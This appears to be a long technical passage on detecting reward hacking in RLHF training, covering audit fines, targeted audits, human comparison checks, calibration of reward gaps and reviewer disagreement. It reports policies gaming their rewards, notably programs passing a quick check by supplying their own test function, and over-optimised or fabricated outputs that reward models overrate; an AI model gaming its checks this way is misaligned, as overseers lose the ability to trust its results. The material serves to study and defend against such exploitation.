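The win rate is the better measure here because the capture index relies on the gold reward, which the audits bring into training. With 2% of outputs audited, the index halved but the win rate barely changed.

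The researchers chose an expected fine of 1 after pilot runs of 150 steps. Without audits, unbacked reward was well above that in a run trained on the gold reward alone. An expected fine of 0.1 closed 17% of that gap, 0.3 closed 20%, and 1 closed 44%. The researchers did not test whether the advantage of frequent audits holds at other expected fines.

### Why frequent mild audits did better

Across the three random conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Nearly all of the rise came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%. Raising the probability from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a point to the win rate. The three runs at 5% varied more than the others (a standard deviation of 1.9 points), so the exact point where the gains level off is uncertain.

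Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. When p times F is 1, the standard deviation of an output's fine is its excess unbacked reward times √((1 − p)/p). This is 7 times the excess when p is 2%, 4.4 times at 5% and twice at 20%. The average fine is the same at all three rates, but at 2% it comes almost entirely from a few large penalties.

The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the average for the other outputs to the same prompt. This difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the output's probability. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits, so at 2% a handful of fined outputs dominated each update. The chance that none of a prompt's eight outputs was audited was 85% at 2%, compared with 17% at 20%, so most prompts at the lower rate provided no information about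 exploitation.

More frequent audits also replace more of the proxy reward with gold reward, which could raise quality even without fines. In the example above, the expected reward is 1.28 with 2% audits and 1.06 with 20% audits, and the entire difference comes from this replacement. Wang and colleagues included a condition without a fine to measure the effect of the replacement alone. At a 5% audit rate, gold reward alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when audits also carried a fine, so most of the gain at that rate seems to come from the fine. They did not run a 20% condition without a fine, so they can't tell how much of the gain at 20% came from the extra gold reward.

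### Targeted audits and their drifting cost

In the targeted condition, the researchers audited only the outputs that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama reward model did. The win rate was 73.1%, the highest of any condition that audited only some outputs. Targeted auditing achieved about 70% of the gain from auditing every output, using 8% as many audits.

However, each targeted audit helped no more than a random one. Every thousand audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points with targeting and 0.28 points with random audits at 5%. Because the flag rate rose from 5% to 8.2% during training, the targeted runs used about 9,800 more audits than planned. Some of those audits probably went to harmless outputs, and targeting missed exploits that both reward models overrated.

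The comparison per audit is somewhat unfair to targeting, because random audits also gained little beyond 5%. If the trend across the three random conditions held, an 8.2% random audit rate would have raised the win rate by less than a point, to about 71.7%. That is still below the targeted result, but the evidence for a real difference is weak, since the 95% interval for the targeted win rate minus the win rate with 5% random audits runs from −1.0 to 5.3 points.

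With a fixed threshold, the policy could also learn to write outputs that fall just below it if training lowers the reward of outputs above it. Economists look for similar bunching in tax data, where people report incomes just under the level at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of score gaps and compared it with the actual number of outputs in a narrow window below the threshold.

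With targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more outputs than the curve predicted. With random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, it contained 0.1% more. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Any avoidance was also small, and the share of outputs above the threshold rose during training instead of falling.

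### When the choice of outputs decides the result

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that targeting audits gave a large advantage on programming problems. A quick check ran each program against tests, but the policy had learned to pass it by supplying its own test function. The audit ran the problem's real tests. At the start, 24% of the policy's programs used this exploit. Each method could audit a third of the programs that passed the quick check, and applied the same penalty to any program caught using the exploit.

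| Programs audited | Share of programs cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passing programs at random | 46–56% |
| All passing programs for randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passing programs, starting with the problems that had the fewest | Near zero |

The successful method needed about half as many audits as the random methods, because it audited a fixed share of passing programs, and as cheating disappeared, fewer programs passed. Its audits therefore took less effort as training went on, whereas the targeted audits in Wang and colleagues' experiment took more.

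The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. If only one program passes, its normalised advantage is 3.75. If 12 pass, each has an advantage of 0.56. Catching a cheating program when few others pass therefore prevents the strongest reinforcement. Disagreement between reward models doesn't measure this effect on training, which could explain why targeting helped so much more here. A team with a reward model could try auditing the flagged outputs with the largest advantages first, although Li and colleagues tested only pass-or-fail checks.

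The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of programs. A passing program earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If all the passing programs for a problem are cheats and an audit lowers their rewards to 0.5, every program for that problem has the same reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages cheating. Lowering their rewards to −2.5 discourages cheating as strongly as the original rewards encouraged it. When audits lowered rewards only to 0.5, auditing the eight problems with the fewest passes left 46% of programs cheating, no better than the 42% for eight random problems.

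Too small a budget also failed. Auditing 10% of passing programs left more than 40% cheating, while 20% brought cheating below 0.3%.

On a separate arithmetic task, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested reweighting as part of the reward. The audits covered 28% of passing answers, so the researchers scaled up each penalty to account for the answers they didn't audit. The reward for a caught answer was −5.94 instead of −0.8. This also stopped the cheating, but final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with targeted audits and ordinary penalties.

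Auditing every passing answer came within about two points of the targeted method, so the loss came from noise and not from the goal of matching a full audit. Wang and colleagues' rare, severe fines also did poorly, which fits this explanation. Weights that correct an estimated rate can harm a policy when a team builds them into the reward.

All of these runs used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and lasted 40 steps. The researchers also treated the audits as error-free, but few audits of helpfulness or style are that reliable.

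### The cost of human audits

Wang and colleagues tested audits on only one small policy with one small reward model. Other reward models did all the auditing, and no person judged the final policies. Larger models or human auditors could behave differently.

If people did the auditing, checking 5% of 307,200 outputs would mean 15,360 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take 1,280 hours, or 160 eight-hour working days. The 20% condition would take 5,120 hours. Each training run finished in about eight hours, so to keep up at the 5% rate, reviewers would have to complete about 26 audits every 48 seconds. That would take about 160 people working at once, unless the team slowed training or applied the results later.

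The reward formula also requires a gold reward on the same scale as the proxy reward. People can't reliably say that an output deserves 0.8 standard deviations. A team would have to convert reviewers' choices between outputs into scores, which adds noise, and a large fine would multiply any mistake. If an output was already over the tolerance and a reviewer judged it 0.2 points too low, the error would lower its reward by an extra 10 points at F = 50, compared with 1 point at F = 5.

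It is more practical to have a stronger reward model audit outputs during training and have people check a sample. The human sample should include outputs the stronger model did not flag, because Li and colleagues warn that training would push the policy toward whatever the auditor misses. Checking 300 random outputs and 150 flagged ones takes 37.5 hours, so the 1,280 hours people would need to audit 5% of outputs would be enough for 34 such checks.

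## Comparing high-reward outputs with human judges

Reviewers in an audit look at one output at a time and can easily miss an exploit that nobody has described to them. In a human comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing where they came from, and picks the better one. If people stop preferring the higher-scoring outputs, the scores no longer track quality, even if nobody can yet explain why.

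Human comparisons revealed overoptimisation in language models as early as 2020. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes policies that summarised Reddit posts, each trained with a different KL penalty so that some could move much further from the starting policy than others. Paid labellers judged the summaries. The best ones had about the same proxy reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Optimising further eventually made the summaries worse. An over-optimised summary of a post by a man who wondered whether he was too old to start gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

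A team can compute the same percentile from its own preference data. Once the policy's average output scores higher than 99% of the outputs in those data, few human choices support scores that high, and new human comparisons become urgent.

### Running the comparison

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model has trained on.
2. Generate one output with the current policy and one with a baseline, which is either the starting policy or the last checkpoint that the team accepted.
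3. Score both outputs with the reward model. Select pairs for review, taking a larger share of those in which the current policy's output scores near the top of the range.
4. Hide which policy wrote which output, and put the two in random order.
5. Have a person pick the better output or declare a tie.
6. Record the choice, both scores, both lengths and the chance that the pair had of being selected.

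Step 3 is needed because a plain random sample contains few of the outputs that matter most. The overall win rate then needs the same reweighting as combined results from flagged and unflagged audits, or the top-scoring pairs will count for too much.

Both policies need the same sampling settings. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found that their trained policies gave better answers without top-p sampling, a common setting that excludes unlikely tokens. If a team used top-p sampling for only one policy, it could mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training.

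The order in which two responses are shown can also affect which one a judge chooses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, had a language model judge every pair in both orders and counted a split verdict as half a win for each side. A human judge would remember the pair, so it's better to randomise the order or show the reversed pair to someone else. Ties also count as half a win, so 100 wins, 60 losses and 40 ties give a win rate of 60%.

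Length needs its own record because people often prefer longer outputs. OpenAI's labellers did, and the policies learned to write summaries of the maximum allowed length. People preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% after OpenAI controlled for length. A team can make a similar adjustment by fitting

P(current output wins) = σ(c + d · log(length of current output / length of baseline output))

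The estimated win rate at equal length is σ(c). The unadjusted rate is still worth reporting, because the extra information in some longer answers makes them better.

### Checking the reward gap against people's choices

The reward gap in a pair is the current output's score minus the baseline output's, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a predicted win rate. The team groups the pairs by reward gap, averages the predicted win rates in each group, and compares them with the share of pairs in which people chose the current policy's output. Suppose 400 comparisons, 100 in each group, give these results:

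| Typical reward gap | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 52% |

In the third row, the 95% interval for the human win rate runs from about 45% to 65%, so chance can't explain the difference from 88%. The scores track people's preferences up to a gap of about 1 point. Outputs that lead by 2 points win less often than outputs that lead by 1, so the policy gained the second point through something that people don't value. The overall human win rate is still 58.5%. A team that looked only at this figure would conclude that training had helped and miss that the highest rewards no longer tracked people's preferences.

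A group's predicted win rate should be the average of its pairs' predicted win rates. If half the pairs have a reward gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 4, their predicted win rates are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Averaging the gaps first gives a gap of 2 and a predicted win rate of 88%. This error can make a sound reward model look overconfident when a group covers a wide range of gaps.

It also matters which policy's output scores higher, because exploits inflate scores mainly in pairs where the current policy leads the baseline. Counting how often people choose the higher-scoring output, whichever policy wrote it, would be a fair test of the reward model on ordinary data, but it would mix these pairs with those in which the baseline leads.

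Bai and colleagues made this comparison for their reward models in 2022, using held-out preference pairs. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied. The researchers warn that such results hold only within the range of scores tested, and report significant failures when training pushed the scores much higher.

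Good calibration on average can also hide large errors on particular kinds of output. In a separate set of test cases, the same researchers found three on which their largest reward model was confidently wrong. Each time, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer, about US presidential elections, contained subtle mistakes. People had written that answer, while the reward model had been trained only on model outputs. If a team suspects a particular exploit, it can run the same check on only the pairs where one output shows that exploit.

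#### Setting the right expectation

A gap of 2 means 88% only if the scores are on the scale that the Bradley-Terry loss produces. Normalised scores aren't, and neither are those of some reward models trained in other ways. *WildReward* (2026) converts gaps to probabilities with

confidence = σ(a · gap + b)

where a and b come from a fit to known choices, a method called Platt scaling. The researchers fitted the two constants on half of their test pairs. On the other half, the confidence differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average.

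A team can fit a and b to human choices between pairs of starting-policy outputs, then keep them fixed. Refitting them on the current policy's pairs would remove the discrepancy the team is looking for, though a refitted value of a is still a useful summary of its size. With b at zero, a human win rate of 55% at a gap of 2 gives a = 0.1, so a point of reward at that gap now indicates a tenth as strong a human preference as it should.

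Pairs of starting-policy outputs also serve as a control for the reviewers. The current reviewers may have different tastes from the people who labelled the preference data, or may agree with one another less. Either would pull the human win rate towards 50% at every score gap. If the reviewers choose the higher-scoring output in only 80% of control pairs with a gap of 2, the win rate for the current policy's pairs at that gap should be compared with 80% rather than 88%.

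Without a control, a difference between scores and human ratings is hard to interpret. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate learning environments, reports an average reward of 0.54 on 128 pages that a person had rated at 0.25 on average, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute the difference to the rater using the lower part of the scale more. They may be right, but an inflated reward would also produce these averages.

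A team can use existing votes for a rough check before it collects any labels. *CHARM* (2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of language models, it compares the win rates implied by these votes with those implied by a reward model's scores. The comparison shows whether the reward model systematically favors one language model's style, and *CHARM* then corrects the scores. This check can't replace fresh comparisons, since nobody on a public site has voted on a policy that is still in training.

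### Accuracy near the top of the reward range

Reward models tend to be least accurate on high-scoring outputs, which training makes the most common. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which both outputs scored above a minimum, and accuracy fell as they raised the minimum. They give three reasons: very good outputs are harder to tell apart, the preference data contain few of them, and two high-scoring outputs usually have similar scores.

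The third reason isn't a fault in the reward model. When two scores differ by 0.3, the model should be right only 57% of the time, whether the scores are high or low. A team can control for this effect by comparing pairs that have the same gap but different average scores. If people choose the higher-scoring output in 73% of mid-scoring pairs with a gap of 1, but in only 58% of the highest-scoring pairs with that gap, the reward model is less accurate at high scores.

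The top of the range can also differ between prompts. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. They concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and probably had room left to improve helpfulness. A calibration check that pooled both kinds of prompt could have hidden the problem by averaging the results.

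*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why reward errors on the highest-scoring outputs matter so much. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's proxy reward. Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The top tenth of those outputs then makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%, so errors in the bottom half hardly affect the result.

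In the same model, suppose the reward model ranks the worse half of outputs correctly but reverses the order of the better half. The output it scores highest is then only average in quality. As β shrinks, the win rate against the starting policy first rises, then falls back to 50%. By contrast, a reward model that ranks only the top 40% correctly is enough for nearly optimal training.

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy in both regions, using rubrics instead of an ordinary reward model. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of its criteria that an output meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also provided the verdicts that counted as correct:

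| Rubric | Accuracy on pairs from a weaker model | Accuracy on pairs from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined using one pair of great answers | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Refined using four pairs of great answers | 68.9% | 49.2% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, and two good answers often meet the same criteria, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Part of the drop comes from rubrics that couldn't separate good answers, and only part from rubrics that ranked them wrongly. The improvement at the top carried over to training, although no person judged either result. In long runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with rubrics refined on several varied pairs kept their quality for much longer.

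Fu and colleagues ran a check similar to the reward-gap check during training, using DeepSeek-V3 instead of human judges. They trained 2-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared the reward model's predicted win rate against the starting policy with the win rate from DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two rose together until the predicted rate reached about 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4 points, but the relationship weakened above that level.

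They then used the predicted win rate as the reward. Because σ flattens out, raising the gap from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to this reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03, so the policy gains little from pushing the gap into the range where the scores are unreliable. After one pass through the training data, the policy won 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting policy on a standard test, compared with 0.1% for a policy trained on the raw scores. The flattened reward helped less with Llama-3.1-8B and a different training algorithm, where the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with the flattened reward. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw scores did slightly better (84% against 81%).

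However, a reward model does not always fail on its highest-scoring outputs. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n outputs. At n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. They measured the tail excess, which is the average true quality of the highest-scoring outputs minus that of all outputs for the same prompt. A negative value means that the highest-scoring outputs are worse on average than a random pick.

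In one experiment, hiding the question from a reward model that scored answers to math problems produced a clear failure. The tail excess for the top 1% fell from +0.054 to −0.031. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. But such failures were rare in public data covering several subjects, policies and reward models, and all of them occurred in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good as the tail excess at predicting where a limit on n would help. The experiments used automatically checked answers and policies that did no further training, so they may understate the problem for a policy that has learned over hundreds of training steps what the reward model overrates.

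The team generates several hundred outputs per prompt with the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and has people compare one from the top 1% with one drawn at random. A win rate below 50% for the high-scoring output is a clear warning. Unlike the reward-gap check, this test uses only the order of the scores, so it works for a reward model on any scale. But it only covers the range sampled, and as Gui and colleagues point out, a pool of 256 outputs can't show what would happen with a larger pool.

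### How many comparisons to collect

The number of comparisons depends mostly on how small a difference the team needs to detect. To tell a true win rate p₁ from an expected win rate p₀, it needs about

n = [ (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so if the true win rate is p₁, the test will detect the difference four times out of five.

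| Expected win rate | True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 200 |
| 50% | 55% | About 780 |
| 50% | 52% | About 4,900 |
| 88% | 80% | About 150 |
| 88% | 75% | About 60 |

At five minutes per comparison, 200 comparisons take 17 hours and 780 take 65 hours. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

When a reward model no longer tracks human preference at high scores, its predictions are often off by tens of percentage points, so 60 to 150 comparisons with a large reward gap can reveal the problem (last two rows). Showing that a policy is slightly better than its predecessor takes many times more comparisons. A team with a small budget should therefore use it on pairs with large reward gaps. These numbers apply to each group separately and, as with audits, assume one comparison per prompt.

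The choice of baseline also affects how many human comparisons a team needs. Suppose further training has lowered a policy's win rate against the starting policy from 70% to 65%. To detect the drop by comparing each checkpoint with the starting policy, the team needs about 1,380 comparisons per checkpoint, or 2,760 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new checkpoint should win about 44% of direct comparisons with the old one, and about 600 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from 50%. The last accepted checkpoint is therefore the better baseline for detecting a recent decline. The starting policy is better for the reward-gap check because it provides more pairs with large gaps.

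Bai and colleagues describe comparing snapshots from different points in training as the rigorous way to test a reward model. Crowdworkers' choices between the snapshots' responses give each snapshot an Elo score, the rating used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points, since a difference of either size predicts a 73% win rate. If the later of two snapshots scores 1.5 reward points higher on every prompt, it should gain 260 Elo points. A gain of only 50 would mean that people preferred it 57% of the time instead of the predicted 82%. If the reward gap varies between prompts, the team should average the predicted win rates before converting them to Elo.

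(A single test at the 5% level assumes that the team looks once. Testing every checkpoint raises the chance of a false alarm and calls for stricter limits.)

### Adding a model judge to the human sample

Language models can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but their choices differ from people's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large set of model verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and a refinement called PPI++ to a paper of 2024. For a win rate, the estimate is

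h + λ · (M − m)

where h is the human win rate on the pairs that people labelled, m is the model judge's win rate on those same pairs, and M is its win rate on all pairs. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++ chooses λ from the data, according to how well the judge predicts human choices.

Suppose a model judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the current policy in 70% of them. People label a random 200 of those pairs. In that sample, the judge picks the current policy 73% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's higher rate in the sample suggests that the sample is slightly too favorable to the current policy, so the estimate moves down from 58% by λ times the 3-point difference, to 55% with λ = 1 or 56.8% with λ = 0.4. The judge picks the current policy far more often than people do, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because it raises both of the judge's rates equally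 and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

How many labels this saves depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If both choose each policy about half the time and the model verdicts are practically unlimited, the number of human labels needed, relative to using people alone, is

1 − 2λρ + λ², with ρ = 2 · (agreement rate) − 1

The best λ equals ρ. These are the human labels that would match the precision of 200 without a judge:

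| Agreement with people | Original method (λ = 1) | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 253 | 173 |
| 74% | 206 | 153 |
| 81% | 150 | 122 |
| 90% | 80 | 72 |

Below 75% agreement, the original method is worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's errors add more noise than its verdicts remove. Choosing λ well avoids this problem, but at 68% agreement it saves only 27 labels out of 200.

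Current model judges mostly fall in the upper part of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a public dataset of model comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 74.3% agreement for GPT-4o on an internal set of human judgments, and 71.0% to 81.2% for three of its own reward models. The datasets differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. A team should measure agreement on its own pairs before counting on any saving.

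Agreement may well be lower on exploited outputs, where the team most needs the labels. In the attacks on reward models described earlier, Llama 405B often failed to notice outputs that people recognised as bad. The reward model used in training is a particularly poor judge. After long optimisation, it may prefer the current policy's output in almost every pair, so M and m would both be close to 100% and the correction close to zero. The estimate would still be valid, but the model verdicts would add almost no information to it.

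The method also requires people to label a random sample of the pairs the judge compared. If the team has oversampled high-reward outputs, it should compute a separate estimate for each score range and weight the estimates by the ranges' true shares. Most versions also assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which pairs people label next, so a team that keeps sending reviewers where the results look worst needs one of the newer adaptive versions.

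*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* filters the judge's labels by training a classifier to predict which comparisons people and GPT-5.2 will agree on, so that the estimate can rely on the more trustworthy labels. A team could also use these predictions to divide the work, leaving ordinary pairs largely to the model judge and giving most of the human hours to high-reward pairs on which the judge is unreliable.

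## What to do when reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who compare the same pair of outputs will often choose differently. Sometimes they disagree because one output looks better than it is, but more often the cause is ordinary, such as a vague prompt. A team therefore has to find the cause before it counts the disagreement as a sign of exploitation.

### How often reviewers agree

Coste and colleagues put typical agreement in preference labelling at 60% to 75%. One of the three sources they cite for this range, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), measured agreement on a different task. Its researchers and labellers picked the best of several outputs, which made matching by chance less likely, and they agreed only 38% to 44% of the time.

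OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and that the researchers agreed among themselves about as often, at 73%. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a baseline summary with a human-written one, but only 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy. A team that compares two neighbouring checkpoints should therefore expect many split votes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), agreement was 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

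Agreement on whole outputs is no higher in newer studies, even when reviewers put in far more effort. In *GDPval* (2025), experts comparing work from their own occupations spent over an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. *MKA* (2026) reports 99.8% agreement when experts judged whether an output met a single factual, quantitative or structural requirement. Reviewers may agree on the facts about two outputs but weigh them differently.

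### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers of the same pair make the same choice. Some of those matches are luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole batch differ. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 pairs in each of two batches:

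| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the current policy's output | 36 | 70 |
| Both chose the baseline's output | 36 | 2 |
| Split | 28 | 28 |
| Raw agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 73% |
| Alpha | 0.44 | −0.04 |

In batch 2, 168 of the 200 labels favour the current policy, so two labels picked at random would differ 27% of the time (2 × 168 × 32 / (200 × 199)). The reviewers differed 28% of the time. Both usually prefer the current policy, but they don't agree on the exceptions.

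The result depends on how the team codes the labels. If it recorded "left" and "right" instead of the policies, random ordering would make the two labels about equally common, and alpha would be about 0.44 in both batches. But that alpha would include agreement that comes from a shared general preference for one policy, whereas coding by policy tests whether reviewers agree about particular pairs.

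Skewed labels can lower chance-corrected agreement even when raw agreement is high. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language-model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but the chance-corrected figure was lower than for the other labels because 86% of answers were in one category. Correlation can also mislead, because it ignores differences in annotators' average ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between annotators' ratings were first read as low but positive agreement. Alpha was only 0.014, partly because one annotator's average rating was 4.35 and another's was 2.86.

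Many preference datasets report Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two reviewers. Some published values are high because the developers removed disagreements first. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included keeping only the three most similar of up to five ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also dropped pairs whose three remaining labels still differed widely, and they report a kappa of 0.89. If reviewers have only two options, any five labels include three that match, so this filter would produce perfect agreement even if reviewers flipped coins. The finer scales in these datasets weaken the effect but don't remove it. A team should measure agreement before it discards any labels.

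### Why votes split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the unfiltered labels of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a vote as split if reviewers preferred different outputs and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, and a pair could have several:

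| What the reviewers disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether safety called for a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
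| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

An exploit that deceives some reviewers would most likely fall in the last row, where some people catch an error and others miss it or think it minor. A team that treated every disagreement as exploitation would therefore usually be wrong.

Reviewers disagree most often about length and format, which reward models also tend to overrate. A disagreement about length isn't evidence of exploitation, because some people want the longer answer. If the policy's answers have become longer than most people like, the reward-gap check should show this across many pairs.

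### A review that finds the cause

The procedure has five steps:

1. Have at least two people judge the pair independently, without seeing each other's choices.
2. Ask each of them for a reason of one or two sentences, written at the time of the choice.
3. If the votes split, show the reviewers all the choices and reasons without names, and ask whether each reason makes sense.
4. Send unresolved splits to an expert with reference material, who doesn't know the scores or which policy wrote which output.
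5. Record the cause and the decision, and make the change that the cause calls for.

| Cause | What the review finds | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | The reasons rest on different readings of the request | The guidelines state how to handle such prompts |
| Differing tastes | Reviewers keep their choices but accept each other's reasons | Nothing, and the split stays in the record |
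| Careless label | A reviewer withdraws the choice | The team removes the label and retrains reviewers who often do this |
| Missing expertise | The reviewers could not judge the content of either output | Specialists take over such prompts |
| Output that looks better than it is | The expert finds a fault behind the detail, fluency or confidence that won votes | The pair goes into the adversarial set if the reward model also prefers the faulty output |

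Suppose the prompt is a question about the invented "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". One output describes the act's provisions, and the other explains that the model can't verify the act. Two reviewers prefer the first because it is "specific and well organised". The third prefers the second and writes, "I can't find this law." A majority vote would reward the fabricated answer. An expert with a legal database can check in minutes whether the act exists. If the reward model also scored the fabricated answer higher, the team has found an exploit.

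When reviewers disagree on a single pair, it can be hard to tell whether some lacked expertise or the output misled them. The team can test this by removing the suspected feature, such as a confident tone, and showing the edited pair to new reviewers. If a larger share of them choose the correct output, the feature was misleading people.

The third step comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached. They failed to confirm 221 of their own. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed the labels attached to those 221 explanations. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted, though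 part of that rise is automatic, since the rule removes labels that others dispute. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours for 500 items, compared with 26 for the first. Preferences depend more on taste, so a team should expect more disagreements to remain.

Showing a reviewer the same pair again, with the outputs in reverse order, can reveal careless labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's harm label changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency can also mean that the person had no real preference. Repeating pairs can't detect when one reviewer consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and another takes it to mean "informative". Reviewers' written reasons can reveal this difference, which clearer guidelines can fix.

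Reviewers' stated reasons can be incomplete, because people don't always notice what influenced them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), reviewers cited stylistic factors such as politeness in only 5.9% of cases. The researchers credit their instructions to focus on substance, but the reviewers may simply have learned which reasons to write down.

Discussion can settle many of the remaining cases. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. That doesn't show they were right, because people can talk each other into a mistake. Reviewers should therefore label independently before any discussion, and those labels should stay on record. At 72% agreement, two labels on each of 200 pairs produce about 56 splits. Expert time is the scarcest resource, so the expert should start with the splits where the reward model strongly prefers one output.

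### What reward models learn from split votes

Developers often reduce several reviewers' labels to the majority's choice before training a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, trained on HelpSteer2, on new pairs of responses. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 when reviewers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When reviewers had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear winner than for a tie. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem, because using a small score gap to identify split votes still worked slightly worse than random guessing in both datasets.

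*Diverging Preferences* proposes a mean-variance reward model that treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 between two outputs as a tie, and a difference of more than 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose two pairs of outputs both have an average difference of zero, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. For the first pair, about 68% of reviewers should call a tie and almost none should have a strong preference. For the second, only 20% should call a tie and 45% should have a strong preference, split evenly between the two outputs. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a difference of zero.

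This model predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary models and was better at recognising when reviewers would split. Given one pair that reviewers strongly split on and one they agreed on, it identified the split pair 58% to 62% of the time, which is still weak. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people differed over taste or over a hidden fault.

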